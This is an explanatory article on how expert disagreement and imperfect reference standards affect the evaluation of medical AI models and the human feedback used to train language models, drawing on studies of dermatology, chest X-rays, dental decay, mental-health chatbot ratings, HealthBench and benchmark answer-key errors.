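Majority labels can also make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose 70% of experts would call each of 20 images positive, and a model gives each image a 70% probability of being positive. A large panel's majority label is "positive" for all 20, so the model looks underconfident by 30 percentage points, even though its probabilities match the share of experts who would call each image positive.

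*Multi-Rater Calibration Error Estimation* (Riera-Marín, López and colleagues, 2026) calculates calibration error from all the readers' answers, which in effect enlarges the test set. With one reader's label for each of the 20 images, the measured share of positives has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With five readers whose answers vary independently, the standard error falls to about 5 points. In tests on several classification and outlining tasks, the new estimates varied less than ordinary ones as the test sets shrank.

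Extra readers help less when they agree. If all five call the same 14 images positive and the same 6 negative, four of them add no information about how the result would change with different images. The measure also compares the model's probabilities with readers' opinions, so it cannot show whether 70% of those patients have the disease.

### When the right answer is a range of possibilities

Dermatologists looking at a photograph often give a ranked list of possible conditions. Earlier evaluations on a test set with 419 conditions had merged several dermatologists' lists for each photograph into one label. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) instead used a statistical model to draw 1,000 sets of probabilities that were plausible given the lists. They scored each AI model against the most probable condition in each draw, which gave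 a range of scores instead of one.

In one case, six dermatologists mainly suspected a haemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels) or a melanoma. One AI model's three suggestions included haemangioma but not melanoma, and another's included both. With a single label of "haemangioma", both models would have been marked correct. Across the draws, the first model's suggestions included the leading condition 70% of the time, and the second model's always included it.

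In at least a quarter of the cases, it was clearly uncertain which condition was most likely. A model's accuracy varied by up to 4% between the most and least favourable draws, and scoring a model against a single label usually overestimated its accuracy. Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but many cases remained uncertain.

The size of the range depends on assumptions. With a different statistical method, the first model's 70% became 52%. Researchers must also choose how much to trust the dermatologists, and they cannot determine the right level from the data. If they trust the dermatologists completely, all the uncertainty disappears, even when the dermatologists disagree.

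The same problem affects systems that give a set of possible diagnoses with a guarantee that it will usually contain the right one. If experts split 60 to 40 between two conditions, a set with only the more popular one contains the majority label but matches only 60% of the experts' answers. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), also led by Stutz, tested sets of skin conditions tuned on voted labels to be right 72% of the time. They fell short of this by 10% on average when checked against individual experts' answers.

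### Labels from images and labels from reports

Soft scores cannot help if the experts' answers measure something other than what the model is for. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) collected two sets of labels for 650 patients at Cambridge hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled each X-ray without seeing its report, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists separately labelled the original reports without seeing the X-rays.

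| Finding | Kappa between radiologists, from images | Kappa between images and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.15 | – |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) | – | 0.22 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.67 | 0.55 |

The radiologists agreed much more closely about the reports, with kappas of 0.80 to 0.94. But two people can agree on what a report says even when the report is wrong, so higher agreement doesn't mean the reports are more accurate. Many findings that the radiologists saw in the images were missing from the reports, and vice versa. Of 165 images that the radiologists labelled positive for atelectasis, 123 had no positive label from the report. Of 148 reports positive for consolidation, 93 had no positive label from the image.

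The choice of labels changed which model came first. For atelectasis, the model that ranked first on the report labels was ninth on the image labels. For consolidation, the top model on the image labels fell to thirteenth when scored on the report labels. Rankings for pleural effusion, which is easier to see, hardly changed. Some models had very similar scores, so small differences could move them several places.

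Even one report can yield two sets of reference labels. In a second set of 735 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the radiologists labelled the "Findings" section, which describes the image, separately from the "Impression", which interprets it. Average kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.31. Fytas and colleagues conclude that image labels are suitable for testing whether a model detects what is visible in an X-ray, and report labels for testing whether it matches a doctor's interpretation, which also draws on the patient's history.

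### Testing a model on its teachers' labels

A model often looks better when the people who labelled its training images also label the test images. Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Mettes and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of deep learning-based AI models for early caries lesion detection*, measured this with X-rays of extracted teeth. They had also scanned the teeth with micro-CT, which shows early decay in much more detail. They trained models on different dentists' labels and tested each on 370 new X-rays, once against the micro-CT reference and once against the kind of labels it had learned from:

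| Training labels | Decay found, by micro-CT | Decay found, by the model's own kind of label |
|---|---|---|
| One dentist (the third of three) | 26% | 40% |
| Majority vote of three dentists | 21% | 33% |
| Consensus meeting | 33% | 44% |
| Micro-CT | 29% | 29% |

All the models trained on dentists' labels agreed significantly more with those labels than with micro-CT. Dentists miss much early decay on X-rays, and a test based on their labels doesn't penalise a model for missing it too. Consensus meetings did not remove the problem.

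The study tested all the models against micro-CT and found no significant difference between the training methods, but it was too small to rule one out. Micro-CT is also a very hard test, because it reveals some decay that may be invisible on an ordinary X-ray. The reference still depended on one dentist, who marked the decay on the scans, and transferring those marks to the X-rays introduced small errors.

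### Kinds of reference standard

Developers can choose among several kinds of reference, each with its own bias:

| Reference | Main bias |
|---|---|
| Single reader | Includes that reader's slips and personal threshold |
| Majority vote | Removes many slips but keeps errors that most readers share |
| Adjudicated panel | May follow its most persuasive member, and often reviews only disputed cases |
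| Biopsy | Covers mostly suspicious cases, and pathologists may disagree about the sample |
| Follow-up | Takes years, loses patients and can confuse new disease with disease that readers missed |

Testing a model only on biopsied cases can misstate its accuracy even when every biopsy result is correct. Suppose a model wrongly flags 40% of harmless skin lesions that look suspicious and 5% of those that look ordinary. If a tenth of harmless lesions look suspicious, the model wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless lesions overall. In a test set of only biopsied lesions, that rate would be near 40%, because doctors rarely biopsy ordinary-looking ones. The test set would also leave out cancers that doctors didn't think to biopsy, so the model's ability to find them would go unmeasured.

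Pathologists' answers are uncertain too, as the melanoma panel's disagreements showed. Endometriosis is a disease in which tissue like the womb's lining grows outside the womb. Scans, surgeons' reports and tissue samples often point to different conclusions about it. *The problem with the ‘truth’* therefore proposes labels that give the likelihood of the disease instead of a yes or no.

Follow-up is most useful for patients who never had a biopsy, such as women whose mammograms looked clear. Developers can use biopsy results for suspicious cases and a year or more of follow-up for the rest. They then have to decide how to count a cancer that appears after 18 months, since it may have been too small to see on the original image.

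### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical AI software before companies can sell it. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency asks developers to describe how they set the reference standard, assess its uncertainty and explain how they handled unclear or missing results. If clinicians set the standard, developers should also describe the grading instructions and how they combined or adjudicated the clinicians' answers. Where applicable, they should report how much the clinicians varied from one another and from their own earlier answers.

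Older FDA guidance on software that detects abnormalities in radiology images recommends that developers state whether the reference came from a biopsy, follow-up, another device or clinicians' readings. FDA guidance is not binding, and neither document requires one kind of reference for every product.

### Models that outperform the experts

Expert labels become a worse test as models improve. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system solved 83% of a set of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the comparison group as general physicians, so the gap might be smaller with specialists. The test was a simulation that did not establish patient outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83%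 on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), but Microsoft plans a hospital study.

The researchers could measure this gap because each case had an expected diagnosis that did not depend on the physicians taking part. If they had instead scored the system against a panel that was right on 36% of the cases, it could have matched the panel on at most 53% (the 36% that the panel got right plus the 17% that the system got wrong). Its score would have fallen by at least 30 points because it was more accurate than the panel.

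A panel can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a panel is right on 85% of yes-or-no questions. Model A is right on 95% and makes errors independently of the panel. Model B is right on 90%, and the panel makes every mistake that B does:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Agreement with the panel | 81.5% | 95% |
| Apparent accuracy after checking only the disagreements | 96% | 100% |

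A's answer differs from the panel's on 18.5% of the questions, and the panel is wrong in about three-quarters of these cases. Counting all these differences as errors by A would make the better model look much worse.

Using biopsies only where the model and the panel disagree corrects A's score but gives B a perfect one, because nobody checks the cases that B and the panel both get wrong. Developers therefore also need outcomes for a random sample of the cases where the model and the panel agree.

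Models and experts do share errors in practice, although shared errors can be hard to tell from faulty labels. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, to diagnose close-up images of skin lesions, including 190 that all the researchers' networks had got wrong and 80 that all had got right. Agreement between the dermatologists' majority answers and the dataset's labels, measured by kappa, was 0.61 on the images the networks had got right but only 0.08 on those they had got wrong.

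The researchers attribute much of this to poor images, but the dermatologists reported quality problems in only 18 of the 270. Selecting images on which every network contradicts the label also tends to pick out wrong labels, and on those images the networks and dermatologists may have been right. On the difficult images, the dermatologists agreed with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.275) more than they agreed with the labels, which fits either explanation. Re-examining the original tissue samples, where they exist, could help show which labels were wrong.

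## What happens when experts rate or train language models?

A question can have many good answers, so developers often cannot check a chatbot's answer against a single correct label. Instead, they ask people to rate answers or choose the better of two. They use these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would approve of an answer, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

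Companies now hire large numbers of experts to help train language models. 凤凰网's Chinese news feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) follows people hired through the data company Mercor to write questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for a good answer. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Developers can test code by running it, but no such test exists for a financial analysis, so they pay professionals to define what makes an analysis good. The article has no data on how often these professionals agree.

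### From comparisons to rewards

Suppose answers A and B have true rewards rA and rB. Most reward learning assumes that people choose between them like this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(rA − rB)))

The number b measures how reliably a person picks the better answer. If answer A is better by 1, someone with b = 0 guesses, someone with b = 0.5 picks A 62% of the time, and someone with b = 2 picks it 88% of the time.

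The system receives only the choices, so it has to assume a value for b. If a teacher with b = 0.5 picks A 62% of the time and the system assumes b = 2, it infers a difference of 0.25 instead of the true value of 1, because 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 × 1.

This mistake does little harm if one teacher makes every comparison, because it shrinks all the differences equally. It matters more when different people judge different qualities. Suppose a doctor with b = 0.5 compares answers whose accuracy makes a difference of 1, and an editor with b = 2 compares answers whose tone makes a difference of 0.5. A system that assumes b = 1 for both will infer differences of 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for tone. It will therefore favour tone over accuracy, although accuracy is worth twice as much.

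A single value of b cannot fix this. If half the choices come from people with b = 0.5 and half from people with b = 2, they choose the better answer 75% of the time when the true difference is 1, which fits b = 1.1. When the difference is 4, they choose it 94% of the time, which fits b = 0.7. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that no single value can represent such a mixed group. It also notes that three well-known projects treated all feedback as coming from one teacher, although annotators and researchers disagreed on 23–37% of comparisons.

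### Choosing among several teachers

Teachers may also be reliable on only part of a task. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) simulated four teachers with different specialities. Sending each comparison to the most skilled teacher instead of a random teacher raised the system's average reward from 259 to 890 on a walking task and from 396 to 756 on a balancing task. The balancing results came from only five runs and varied widely. The simulation also identified the most skilled teacher for each comparison, but developers working with real experts would have to estimate who that was.

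Some comparisons fall outside every teacher's speciality, so the researchers tried pairing only similar behaviours. This raised the walking reward slightly, to 950, but lowered the balancing reward to 580, possibly because comparing similar behaviours provides little information.

The most reliable teacher isn't always the most informative. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, show that mistakes can reveal how much better one answer is. Suppose a system knows that A is better than B, but not whether the difference is 1 or 2:

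| Teacher | Picks A if the difference is 1 | Picks A if the difference is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost guessing (b = 0.01) | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Fairly reliable (b = 1) | 73% | 88% |
| Almost perfect (b = 10) | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

Only the middle teacher's choices can distinguish the two possibilities within a reasonable number of questions.

When a system must make trade-offs, it matters how much better one option is than another. Freedman and colleagues give the example of recommending conferences to a student who likes application papers best, benchmark papers next and theory papers least. One conference has 80% application and 20% theory papers, and another has 20% application and 80% benchmark papers. Benchmark papers are worth 5 to the student and theory papers 1. If application papers are worth 8, the first conference is better (6.6 against 5.6). If they are worth 6, the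 second is better (5.2 against 5.0). A professor who always ranks the three types correctly gives the same answers in both cases, so those answers can't determine which conference to recommend.

Barnett and colleagues tested a system that selects the teacher whose feedback is predicted to reduce its error most. In simulated restaurant recommendations with 21 teachers, this worked better than always using the most reliable teacher. The system first used reliable teachers to learn which restaurants were better, then noisier ones to learn how much better. It was given each teacher's reliability, b, in advance.

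Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate b when all the teachers compare the same pair and the better answer is known. If P is the share of times a teacher picks the worse answer, then:

b × true difference = log((1 − P) / P)

For a difference of 1, a teacher who is wrong 12% of the time has a b of about 2, and one who is wrong 38% of the time has a b of about 0.5.

This method assumes that teachers want the same thing and differ only in skill. Suppose two psychiatrists prefer a warm answer and a third always prefers an answer that reminds the user that it came from an AI. If the developer treats the majority's choice as the better answer, the third psychiatrist will look worse than someone who guesses. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased reliability estimates could lead a system to consult some groups too rarely and exclude their perspectives.

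### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found such a conflict among real experts. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together.

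| Factor | ICC for one rater | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

All the intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) were below 0.40, a common threshold for poor reliability. The ICC across all factors was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from real differences between responses. ICCs can also be low when the responses are similar in quality, because there is little real difference to detect.

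Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 as a sign that when one psychiatrist gave a high score, others gave a low one. A constant gap between raters can also make alpha negative. If one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2, they are always 2 points apart, whereas two scores drawn at random from all their ratings would be 2 points apart only half the time. Agreement is then worse than chance, which makes alpha negative, even though neither rater scored any response above another.

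The scores for boundaries came close to this pattern. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 and averaged 2.1, while psychiatrist A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5 and averaged 3.8.

Responses about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed. Scores for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts differed from the response's mean score by 0.598 points on average, compared with 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The average difference was slightly larger, at 0.602, for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale, so disagreement was common on every topic.

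In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot cannot know these, C gave high scores for boundaries only to responses that explicitly said they came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

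Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because of coherent clinical philosophies, not measurement error. For boundaries, C's consistent scores and stated rule are good evidence for this conclusion, but the wording of the scale probably widened the gap. A response scored 2 if it had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. To score 4, it had to state the chatbot's role clearly and recommend professional care when needed. A response that recommended a doctor but never mentioned being an AI fitted neither description, so A and C could each find support for their score.

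The evidence about harm is harder to interpret. The paper describes C as seeing the most potential harm, because C gave the highest harm scores (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood). But on the published scale, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so these scores would mean C found the responses safest.

### Physicians' judgments in HealthBench

In HealthBench, a large test of chatbots' answers to health questions, physicians read a conversation and a chatbot's response, then judge whether the response meets one written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 response-criterion pairs.

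Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in the yes-or-no labels and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was at the level of individual cases. Medical specialty and the wording of the criteria explained little of the disagreement. A model that used simple features of the text predicted disputed cases with an AUC of only 0.58, compared with 0.78 for the best model that predicted disputed retinal photographs.

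Missing information was a better clue. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of disagreement with those for conversations with no uncertainty. For missing context, it is (0.28 / 0.72) / (0.132 / 0.868), or about 2.55.

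Genuine medical ambiguity may have made no difference because the physicians were judging responses rather than choosing treatments. They can disagree about the best drug and still agree that a response describes the evidence as uncertain. The result for missing context may also depend partly on the criteria, because physicians disagreed most (30.0%) on those about seeking context, which probably apply more often to conversations that lack it.

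### Do experts differ in stable ways?

Jafari and colleagues found large, consistent differences between individual experts, while Borgohain and Mariathas found almost none. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Jafari and colleagues | Borgohain and Mariathas |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 3 psychiatrists | 186 physicians |
| Raters per response or case | 3 | 2 in 94.1% of cases |
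| Task | Broad qualities, such as empathy | One specific criterion at a time |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | Yes or no |
| Repeated ratings | None | None |

HealthBench physicians said "yes" 77% of the time, so two of them would disagree by chance on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). They actually disagreed on 22.5%, which gives an overall kappa of about 0.36, not far above the psychiatrists' ICC of 0.269.

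The main difference is that the 2.4% covers only level noise, or how lenient each physician is overall. Two physicians can be equally lenient overall and still disagree often if one is strict about disclaimers and the other about empathy. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to be strict on some criteria and lenient on others, these differences accounted for half of the criterion's 15.8%. Stable differences between physicians therefore explain about 10% of the variation, not 2.4%. Among the psychiatrists, too, A and C differed by 1.69 points on boundaries but only 0.55 across all factors.

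The scale also matters, because yes-or-no answers hide many differences in strictness. Two physicians who would rate a response 3 and 5 out of 5 will both answer "yes" if the pass mark is 3, but will disagree if it is 4.

Jafari and colleagues also chose psychiatrists with different specialities and theoretical approaches. One unusual rater has a large effect in a group of three. In HealthBench, removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

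Only part of the 81.8% in HealthBench is disagreement, because the calculation had no separate term for the quality of each response. A kappa of 0.36 implies that physicians judging the same case share about 36% of the variation in their labels. The criteria account for 8 to 16 points of this, so the other 20 to 29 points are probably real differences between responses. Subtracting those points from the 81.8% leaves roughly 53–61% of the variation for physicians' reactions to particular cases and their own inconsistency.

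Neither study can separate those two sources, because nobody rated the same response twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency could account for 20–40% of the case-level variation, but they base this on a study in which pathologists repeated only 53% of their own diagnoses of atypia. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) similarly reports that when an expert divided the same text into labelled segments again months later, most divisions stayed the same but many labels changed.

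### What to do with conflicting ratings

Averaging is the usual remedy, and it makes scores more stable. The average of the three psychiatrists' scores had an ICC of 0.525, compared with 0.269 for one psychiatrist. If further raters differed in the same way as these three, a total of nine would be enough for an ICC of 0.75, but scores for boundaries alone would need 32.

Jafari and colleagues object that averaging one psychiatrist's 4 with another's 2 gives a 3, which reflects a standard neither holds. They consider averaging a policy choice because it affects which mistakes the chatbot makes and which users are harmed. A developer could defend a compromise as reasonable for a chatbot that serves everyone, but a compromise can also be incoherent, for instance if it rewards half-hearted disclaimers that satisfy neither expert.

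Experts can also discuss their disagreements. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting large language models, recommends discussing only selected disagreements, after independent ratings. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would help with boundaries, since one psychiatrist would have to abandon a defensible view. As psychiatrist B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." However, clearer definitions resolved many of the retina specialists' disagreements in Krause and colleagues' study, and the gap in the boundaries scale could be similar.

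Developers could instead keep the views separate. Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their clinical approach before rating, so that developers can label each score with that approach. A crisis service could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its users. Developers of a general chatbot cannot do this as easily because they do not know whether the next user will be in crisis. Training a separate model for each approach also requires many ratings from experts who share it, and with only three psychiatrists, developers cannot distinguish a shared philosophy from one person's habits.

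Clearer rubrics would help if experts disagree about what the questions mean. In HealthBench, the choice of criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in disagreement, so rewriting the worst criteria to match the average would remove little of it. This result does not show what would happen if all 34 criteria were more precise.

In other fields, agreement varies more from one criterion to another. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people grading students' answers reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on 32 of 72 medical criteria but only 5 of 31 in economics. Even after several rounds of calibration, experts who rated conversations about conflict resolution and project management reached kappas of only 0.45 to 0.64 in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026).

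Language models can help find labelling instructions that need work. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a process in which several models label the same material and experts concentrate on the cases where the models disagree. In one version, the experts explain their labels, and a model uses the explanations to write clearer instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports this approach. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that the models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts that the models labelled differently. The method will miss instructions that all the models misread in the same way.

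Adding context is the way to reduce disagreement that HealthBench best supports, although missing context and unclear wording explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. These problems affected 3,420 of the 8,526 cases that had uncertainty labels. If disagreement on those cases fell from 28.0% to 13.2%, the overall rate would fall from about 19% to 13%, a reduction of nearly a third. This estimate assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement, but the study did not add the information to test whether it did.

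The psychiatrists also lacked context. B said that he or she had to imagine who would receive each response, and that another rater might imagine someone else. A description of the user would help, but would not settle whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI. Real users also leave out important details, so developers who test chatbots only on complete descriptions will not learn how the chatbots respond when something is missing.

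### Errors in expert-written answer keys

Some tests avoid ratings by asking questions with one correct answer, but experts still have to write the answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a collection of very hard academic questions. Its reviewers were told to spend about three to five minutes on each question and did not have to verify an answer that would take more than five minutes to work out.

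The organisers also discarded exact-answer questions that a language model got right. This made the remaining questions harder, but it also raised the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. A model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly and never matches a wrong key. The filter then keeps 190 questions with correct keys and all 50 with wrong keys, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

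The research organisation FutureHouse audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions and found that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI, and released a smaller set of checked questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the exam, distinguishes faults in the question, the answer and the worked solution. For example, a question may leave out a necessary condition even though its answer is correct under the condition the author had in mind.

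GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, seems to have fewer errors. Experts in the relevant fields matched its answer key 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting mistakes they clearly recognised afterwards, according to the model-tracking site labindex. The site also cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that about 8% of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the most widely used subset, may be invalid.

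That would be about 16 questions. By September 2026, the best model had matched the key on 95.45% of the subset, or 189 questions, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026). It missed nine, so if the estimate is right, it must have matched the key on at least seven of the 16. Some of those keys may be correct even though the question is flawed, or the model may have made the same mistakes as the question writers or seen the answers in training. Whatever the reason, differences of a point or two between the best models are weak evidence of differences in their knowledge of science. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

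Wrong answer keys can also distort comparisons between models that are much further apart. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom. After reviewers corrected the benchmark, the model ranked second from the top.
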